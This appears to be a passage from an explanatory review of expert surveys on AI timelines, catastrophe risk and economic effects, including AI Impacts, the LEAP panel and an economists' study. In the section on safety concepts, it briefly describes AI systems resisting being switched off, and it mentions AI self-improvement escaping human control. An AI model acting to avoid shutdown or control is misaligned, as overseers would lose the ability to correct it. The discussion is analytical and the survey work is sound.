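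Some of the known biases have the opposite effect. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who responded expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher extinction estimates. Women also responded less often and gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of those invited.

Self-selection can distort a result much more than this when organisers don't take such precautions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard University event on the subject, using a version of the general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The wording was slightly different and the audience weren't AI researchers, but most of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

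Another complaint is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may write "5%" because it feels like a small number. One study that Grace discusses provides some evidence for this. When researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower.

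Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which can't all be clumsy ways of writing "almost never", and that people who have thought about the subject a lot give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her reply is a good answer to the idea that 5% is a rounding error, but a weaker one to the possibility that many respondents have no stable number and write "5%" to mean something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If a change of format can move an answer by a factor of a million, even in one unusual study, it's hard to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as a measurement. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and claims only that they refute the old assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried.

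She also concedes that it is unclear what respondents have in mind. The question covers "disempowerment" as well as extinction, and some respondents commented on outcomes other than everyone dying. A headline about a 5% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" therefore overstates what respondents said.

### The people the survey misses

Companies that build the most advanced models now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, so the sample probably underrepresents their researchers. Some have given estimates in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. That is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment with no time limit. Geoffrey Irving, who used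 to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half in a video interview series from the nonprofit Palisade Research. But Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that safety staff are heavily over-represented among them. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they are weak evidence of what the typical engineer at the same companies thinks.

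For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a more balanced group of 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. If that difference holds more widely, a survey with too few company researchers will produce later forecasts than the field as a whole would give, though 25 interviews are too few to estimate how much later.

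### Does familiarity with safety ideas explain the disagreement?

Estimates range from 0% to 70% among people with similar training. To look for an explanation, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety concepts and their reactions to the main arguments in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control.

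Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the arguments behind this concern. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried.

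The survey can't show that some respondents are unworried because they haven't read about AI risk. People who are already anxious about AI may seek out the literature and pick up its vocabulary. An engineer who has never met the technical term may still understand that a system could resist being switched off. Familiarity with an argument also isn't evidence that the argument is sound.

The AI Impacts data suggest the relationship is weaker than Field's result implies. In that much larger sample, people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, and those who had thought about them a great deal gave only somewhat higher estimates. The two surveys measured different things, since a person can think about a subject for years without reading the safety literature. Even so, if unfamiliar researchers give the same median as the rest, unfamiliarity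 can't be the main reason researchers' estimates differ so widely.

The kind of knowledge seems to matter too, since Tully and colleagues found that people with more factual knowledge of AI feared it less. Knowing how a language model works is different from knowing why some people think it could be dangerous, and the two may have opposite effects on fear.

### Whether current methods are enough

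Researchers also disagree about whether today's techniques can lead to human-level AI. The news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers this question between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be.

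At least 19 of the 54 respondents who said that a breakthrough was necessary also said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Of all 103 respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five years. Together that is 68 people, so at least 19 of them must also be among the 54. The people in both groups either expect the breakthrough soon or believe that it has already happened.

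The sample is small, so chance could move these percentages by nearly ten points in either direction, and the respondents may not be typical of the field. The definition is also much easier to meet than the AI Impacts one, since a system could match a trained person across a wide range of work and still fall far short of beating everyone at everything. This explains at least part of the gap between 2042 and "it already exists".

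*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In the fourth AI Impacts round, 34% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, which included several serious incidents with AI agents, but the questions were worded differently and the later sample was tiny, so the size of any shift can't be determined.

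### Answers that progress has overtaken

The clearest forecasting failure so far is in mathematics. In the 2023 round, VentureBeat reported, researchers expected AI to take about 22 years, until roughly 2045, to prove theorems worth publishing in leading journals. By September 2026, people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites among recent advances. Journals will need time to judge that work, but 2045 is no longer a sensible middle estimate.

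Forecasts for more practical tasks have held up better. The same researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2028 of building a payment-processing website from scratch, and of downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding agents can now do both kinds of work. Arriving two years before the 50% date is consistent with a good forecast, so these answers look reasonable, if slightly cautious.

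Nobody can yet check whether the forecasts of 2042 and 2098 are accurate. Both come from people who answered in December 2024, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. The task date has moved earlier in each round of the survey, once by 13 years, so 2042 is better evidence of what researchers thought at the end of 2024 than of what they think now.

Extinction estimates may have changed less than the news suggests. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten researchers in the Cybernews survey gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That is close to the 41% to 51% who answered 10% or more to AI Impacts' direct questions in 2023, although "catastrophe" could cover much milder events than extinction.

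## A forecasting panel of scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to find out whether an economist and a computer scientist, for example, would answer the same question differently. Earlier surveys can't show this, because AI Impacts surveys only AI researchers and Pew Research Center treated everyone from model builders to ethicists as one group. About once a month, the institute asks the panel five or six questions, and it plans to continue for at least three years.

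Most LEAP questions have a set date and a source for determining the answer. For example, panellists forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2030. On questions like this, they give low, middle and high estimates and explain their reasoning in writing.

Murphy and colleagues, who run the panel, pay experts about $167 per survey and add prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The prizes give panellists a reason to state what they believe rather than what they would like others to believe, at least on questions that resolve soon enough for the prizes to be paid. AI Impacts paid respondents the same amount whatever they answered.

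### Who is on the panel

| Group | People in the first three surveys | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Most work at think tanks and research groups such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Recruited through Good Judgment, a forecasting company |
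| Public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in the institute's earlier studies |

LEAP's 339 "experts" fall into four professional groups. The institute gives each profession equal weight when it reports an expert median, so the large policy group doesn't dominate. LEAP has no category for journalists or investors.

The institute looked for the people whom a government would be likely to consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI and new technology, contributors to the largest models, and research staff at policy organisations. The full lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people had completed at least one survey. Industry staff were the hardest to recruit, with 57 taking part out of 1,640 on the lists, compared with 96 out of 881 policy researchers. (The institute may not have invited everyone on the longer lists.)

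People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, were more willing to join. Many of its members treat AI catastrophe as a priority. Murphy and colleagues counted 28% of respondents as having ties to the movement, compared with 14% of the people they had set out to represent, though their definition was broad enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI laboratories were under-represented, at 8% instead of 18%. Reweighting the answers to correct both imbalances barely changed the results, which suggests that neither imbalance distorted them much. The reweighting could not rule out distortion from traits that the institute didn't record.

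The public sample needs more caution. The institute weights it to match the US population by age, sex, race, income, education and party, but its members have already stuck with forecasting projects lasting several weeks. The median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for experts and 90 for superforecasters.

### What the groups expected in 2025

The first three surveys, or "waves", ran in the second half of 2025. Panel experts mostly expected more from AI than the public did.

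| Forecast | Panel experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that come from AI-discovered drugs | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least equals that of electricity or the car | 63% | 43% |

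(FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, many of which would take a doctoral student days. The last row gives averages and the others medians.)

Across 68 forecasts of this kind, the public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and significantly more in 21%. The typical gap was modest. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and slower progress about 42% of the time.

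The public also had higher short-term expectations for AI-discovered drugs than experts did, forecasting that they would make up 2.5% of new-drug sales in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6%. Experts who explained low forecasts for that year often mentioned how long drug approval takes. Knowing a field can lower a person's forecasts for the next two years while raising them for the next fifteen.

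Superforecasters' forecasts were close to the experts' on most questions and usually lower where the two differed. They predicted that driverless cars would make up 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, below even the public's 12%. The exception was drug discovery, where they forecast 45% for 2040, almost double the experts' figure.

### Small differences between the professions

LEAP offers little support for the common view that economists doubt AI while company staff oversell it. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on each of the 68 forecasts and found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. If the professions held identical views, a 5% significance threshold would still produce about 20 by chance.

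The extra dozen differences may not be real, because the comparisons aren't independent. One person's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 tend to be high or low together, so a chance difference in one is likely to appear in the other.

Comparisons of small groups can also miss real differences. With two groups of 76 people, the gap would have to reach about 18 points to pass the threshold. Experts and the public differ by 16 points on the same scale, so any single comparison between, say, computer scientists and industry staff would miss a gap that size more often than it found it. But if gaps that large were typical between professions, roughly a third of the 408 comparisons should have detected one, and fewer than a tenth did. So the professions on the panel probably differ from each other less than experts differ from the public.

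That conclusion applies to the kind of people LEAP recruits. Its economists are mostly professors, many of whom study AI, and their views may differ greatly from those of a bank economist who has never read a paper on the subject. Only about a quarter of the industry group works at the five leading companies. The institute also chose people prominent enough to advise governments. If they read the same reports and attend the same meetings, they may come to think alike whatever their training.

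### Doubt and disagreement in equal parts

The experts disagree a great deal, even if their disagreements don't follow profession. Murphy and colleagues used the law of total variance to split the variation in expert forecasts. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of it, and disagreement between experts for 51%.

In the forecast for work hours, a typical expert's uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement among experts. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and saw a 50% chance that the true figure would fall between roughly 9% and 28%. The middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%.

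Among the public, people's uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for only 37% of the variation. In Pew Research Center's survey, the public chose "not sure" more often than specialists on most questions about what AI can do. But in LEAP's numerical forecasts, members of the public give narrower ranges relative to how much their answers differ from one another. A person can feel unsure about AI in general and still give a fairly narrow range.

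The experts' written explanations suggest why they disagree. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one by mid-2025. The bottom quarter of experts gave a 30% chance or less that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, while the top quarter gave 81% or more. Experts with high forecasts cited AI's results in mathematics competitions and a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to a solution. Experts with low forecasts replied that competition problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas the Millennium Prize Problems need new ideas.

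Although the question had detailed criteria, some of the gap came from forecasters reading it differently rather than disagreeing about mathematics. Those who gave high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speeding-up of human work as substantial help, while those who gave low ones noticed that the rules required a contribution people probably couldn't have made without AI. Some also pointed out that the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

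### The heads of AI companies

Murphy and colleagues set these forecasts beside public statements by the people who run the leading companies:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In May he said it could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
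- Elon Musk of xAI wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps all humans by 2027 or 2028.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI might come in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end.

In Murphy and colleagues' summary, the company heads expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Hassabis's statement points to 2030–2035, so the heads agree less than the summary implies.

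The panel's forecasts fit poorly with the most aggressive of these claims. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030. That is slower than the 6.8% growth the recent trend would give, but far from mass replacement. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4% or more.

Part of the conflict is between claims about what AI can do and claims about its effects. One panellist argued that as AI speeds up most of the economy, the parts it can't speed up will matter more, just as a blocked canal disrupts more trade when world shipping grows. By this argument, someone could accept Amodei's date for AI capabilities and still forecast little change in employment by 2030. Other panellists rejected the dates themselves, citing failed predictions by the same people, such as Musk's on self-driving cars.

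Company heads see systems before anyone else, but their promises also help them raise money. LEAP can't show which influences their forecasts more. The panel's industry members didn't stand out from its professors, which suggests that the dates company heads give aren't typical of the industry. But only 20 panellists came from the five leading companies, so LEAP is weak evidence of what those companies' engineers think. The panel's cautious forecasts aren't necessarily right either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 14% on a hard coding test for 2026, and a model had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results.

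### AGI by 2050, on a condition

In wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI directly. Under its demanding definition, a system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

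The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median probability of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does, their median forecast for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Dropping the assumption makes the forecast later. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, given that it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is

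$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40.$$

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50), which happens around 2057, about halfway between the 2050 and 2065 dates. This figure is rough because it combines medians that may belong to different people, but it's a better answer than 2050 to the question most readers have in mind. By the same method, the overall chance by 2039 is about 20%, so the median expert gives a low probability even to Hassabis's later date, 2035.

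The institute also asked when more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. Panellists who expect their colleagues to be slow to admit it would give a later date than their own estimate for AGI, and those who expect a new release to convince their colleagues too soon would give an earlier one.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date, 2047. They also expected faster progress than the experts on a nearer-term question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. In 2025, superforecasters had usually been more cautious than the experts.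 The questions are different, so superforecasters may not have changed their minds, but other answers from the same wave suggest that they did to some extent.

### What changed in nine months

Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have mattered by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies roughly as seismologists rank earthquakes. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

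Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25. Because many of the same people answered both times, this comparison doesn't depend on who joined or left the panel.

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The average forecast rose modestly, even though a fair number of participants lowered theirs. The clearest shift was in the level that each expert thought most likely. The share choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%.

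### Hopeful people who expect serious harm

The same wave included a question on whether AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive. In wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a major harm event by 2050, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

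| | Panel experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a somewhat or very positive effect over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The most hopeful group gave the highest chance of serious harm, and the least hopeful group gave the lowest. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a technology that may run power grids and weapons, and a person can expect such an event and still think the benefits will outweigh it. Experts most often imagined errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. The public may give a lower figure because it expects AI to be less capable, and therefore less likely to be trusted with systems like power grids, where it could do serious harm.

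Pew Research Center found nearly the same optimism as LEAP among specialists (56%) but far less among the public (17%, compared with LEAP's 42%). The surveys took place 20 months apart and may have offered different answer options. A more likely explanation for the gap in public optimism is that people who volunteer for long forecasting projects like technology more than other people do, and that weighting by age or income doesn't correct for this.

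In wave 8, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. More experts than members of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions (58.3% compared with 36.9%), and 39% of the public expected people to get worse at them.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 also asked about a far larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts on the assumption of slow and of rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' median forecasts were:

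| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a particular scenario, so the experts' overall estimate would also depend on how likely they think each scenario is. These figures can't simply replace the AI Impacts results, because the two surveys define disaster differently. Only the AI Impacts survey would count a peaceful but permanent loss of human control, and it might not count a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, which this survey would.

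Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this century to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share was roughly 30%. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI will have some part in almost any disaster, including a pandemic or a nuclear war, while those who gave low shares treated such dangers as largely separate from AI. The experts partly disagree about what "AI-related" means, so their figures could differ a good deal even if they expect the same events.

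The institute's summary compares experts, superforecasters and the public, but not the four professions. The finding that the professions hardly differ comes from questions about progress and adoption in 2025, so it may not hold for questions about catastrophe. For example, economists and AI company staff could agree on how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether anyone can control it.

The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Experts thought it as likely as not that the US, the UK or the EU would block or limit an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute didn't count this because both models had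 already been released.

### Longer lives, no happier

In wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the panel answered questions about AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The experts forecast that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, would kill 500,000 in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress.

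These hopes are consistent with the risk forecasts from a month earlier. A median describes the middle outcome, so an expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe can still forecast a median life expectancy of 95 without that figure reflecting the catastrophe. Quoting only one of the two waves will make the panel seem either careless about risk or very afraid of it.

The experts expected rich countries to gain more than poor ones from rapid AI progress. In that scenario, they forecast that growth in advanced economies would reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, while growth in emerging and developing economies would stay near 6%. Some argued that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poor countries' usual route out of poverty. Many also doubted that new treatments would greatly reduce deaths from infectious disease in the near term,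 because weak health systems and poverty keep the number high.

The panel expected happiness to change little by 2040, however fast AI improves. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much. That is a sound reason to forecast little change, but it also means the forecasts may reflect the measure's insensitivity to major events more than any judgement about AI.

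### Disputes over the questions

The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. Their forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. This was LEAP's most quoted early result, but it was reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had forecast how panellists would vote, not how likely rapid progress was.

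Suppose that a respondent sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should forecast is

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%.$$

Conversely, a respondent who had the same view of her colleagues and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. But many respondents probably skipped this arithmetic and gave their own probability, as one superforecaster on the panel later admitted doing. Nobody knows who read the question which way, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress. The comparison with the public's average answer of 26% is equally hard to interpret.

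The institute corrected its wording and defended the question. Its researchers wanted something they could score, and a vote can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that asking about the group separates a stubborn panellist's own view from his colleagues' views. They added that their main findings rest on many other questions. That last point is fair, since forecasts of driverless taxis or electricity use don't have this problem. But as titotal replied, one number can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. He suggested asking for the plain probability first and adding a question that can be scored.

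Critics also objected to the scenarios. Respondents couldn't answer "none of these", so someone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" along with people who expected steady improvement. Even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A reader commenting on titotal's post noted that the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

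One of the LEAP paper's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that the question asked for the best overall match, not for every detail to come true. The author said that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and that LEAP's impact scale covers a wider range of outcomes, and added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This last point shows how differently experts see present systems, but the reply doesn't remove the objection. The later waves also use "slow progress" as their point of comparison, so a 2% chance of catastrophe under slow progress isn't an estimate of the risk if AI stops improving.

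The third dispute concerns the institute's February 2026 summary of wave 5. In that wave, the institute had asked when AI would beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, and the institute called them the most "bullish" group in its blog post. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this overstated their view. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the contest.

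Its complaint has some merit. Many superforecasters who predicted an early AI win had also explained why it would mean little. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. New AI systems also get a chance to beat the human score every two weeks. If each attempt had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64%.

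The blog post said that people disputed the importance of the milestone but left out these reasons, which were in the institute's full report. Not every superforecaster thought the test was easy to beat; one called the last stretch of improvement "brutally hard" for AI. The 2028 date accurately records when they expected a machine to pass this test, but for many of them it also partly reflected a low opinion of the test.

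## What economists and AI professionals expect AI to do to the economy

LEAP found that economists and AI company staff make similar forecasts, but most of those forecasts were about AI itself or single markets such as ride-hailing. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect growth, jobs and inequality across the whole US economy.

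The median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year in 2045–2049, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. When Karger and colleagues told the economists to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030, their median forecast rose only to 3.5%. The median AI professional forecast 5.3% under the same assumption.

### Who took part

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3%, finished the survey. They removed 26 who didn't meet their criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably put off many people even though it paid $100 an hour. A 3% response rate leaves a lot of room for non-response bias, more than the 10% response rate in the latest AI Impacts survey does.

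The economists who answered were younger, more often European and less widely cited than the invited group as a whole. The researchers weighted the answers by experience and region, which made the growth forecasts slightly more cautious and the employment forecasts more extreme. They couldn't correct for interest in AI in the same way. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous people, such as Nobel prize winners.

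The AI professionals were 27 research and engineering staff from AI companies and 25 researchers from policy organisations, and the 5.3% figure combines both groups. Members of the public came from an online survey service, and their answers weren't weighted to match the US population.

### Three versions of 2030

The study's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030.

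- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that would take five days. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI is better than any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent. It can write a prize-winning book and negotiate the contract, and robots can help in any home or factory.

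On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Economists and AI professionals gave almost the same chance of at least moderate progress, at 61% and 62% respectively.

Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would consider each scenario the best match in 2030. This wording has some of the ambiguity that titotal found in LEAP's version, but the problem is probably smaller here because respondents did not have to predict how a vote would divide.

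### Growth forecasts

Each respondent made an overall forecast, based on everything they believed about AI and the economy, and then a forecast for each scenario, assuming it occurred. The table gives group medians. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile, so a typical respondent gave growth roughly an 80% chance of falling within them.

| Annual US growth | Economists | AI professionals | Superforecasters | Public |
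|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Overall forecast, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| With rapid progress, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| With rapid progress, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Range with rapid progress, 2045–2049 | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

The groups' medians are much closer together than the ends of any one group's range. The public gave the narrowest range, though it presumably knows the least about the subject. LEAP found a similar pattern.

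The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%. The two long-run forecasts they found for the late 2040s were lower still, at 1.3% and 1.6%, partly because the population is ageing. The economists therefore seem to expect AI to keep growth roughly unchanged by offsetting a slowdown that official forecasters expect.

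Small differences in growth also add up over time. An economy growing 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing 3.5% doubles in 20. The researchers project that rapid AI progress would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be under the economists' overall forecast.

The economists expected little economic change even from very capable AI. In their written explanations, they most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. The economists also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

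The low forecast for 2025–2029 is easy to defend, because the scenarios describe the end of 2030 and most of those years would pass before AI became so capable. It's harder to explain why the economists expected growth to rise only from 3.3% to 3.5% over the following two decades, when businesses would have had time to adopt the technology. One possible reason, Karger and colleagues suggest, is that respondents anchored on the historical data the survey prominently displayed.

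### Jobs and who gains

The economists expected rapid AI progress to affect work more than economic growth. Their main measure was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in early 2025. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected it to fall to 55% by 2050, with a range from 45.5% to 61%. AI professionals expected 54%, superforecasters 54.6% and the public 57.7%.

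Some of that fall would happen anyway as the population ages. Even if AI progress is slow, the economists expected participation to drop to 59.2%. The difference between the two scenarios is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of the roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over. The researchers rounded this to 10 million lost jobs and cautioned that the two scenarios could also differ in ways other than the pace of AI progress.

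Unemployment barely moved in the same forecasts. With rapid progress, the economists expected a rate of 6% in both 2030 and 2050, compared with 5% in their overall forecasts. AI professionals expected 8% in 2050, still below the 10–20% that Amodei has said AI could cause within a few years. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can stay low while millions give up. Combining the economists' two medians for 2050 gives a clearer picture:

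$$55\% \times (1 - 0.06) \approx 52\%.$$

In this scenario, about 52% of adults would have a job, compared with about 60% in early 2025. The AI professionals' medians imply just under 50%. An economist who forecasts 6% unemployment in this scenario is therefore also forecasting a large drop in the share of adults who work.

The economists also expected that if AI progressed rapidly, workers' share of total economic output, known as the labour share, would fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050. AI professionals expected it to fall to 40%. This helps to explain why AI professionals expected faster growth than the economists did but a lower median household income, $95,000 compared with $100,000, after adjusting for inflation. The figure in 2023 was $80,610. The economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

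With rapid AI progress, the economists expected white-collar jobs to keep roughly their present share of the labour force, about a fifth, through 2050, contrary to much of the public debate about office work. Superforecasters expected that share to fall to 16%. The economists expected skilled trade and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% to 8%, and care and service jobs to grow to 57%. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between the economists' forecasts for 43 groups of occupations and a published measure of how exposed each group is to language models.

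### Probability and effect in a worked example

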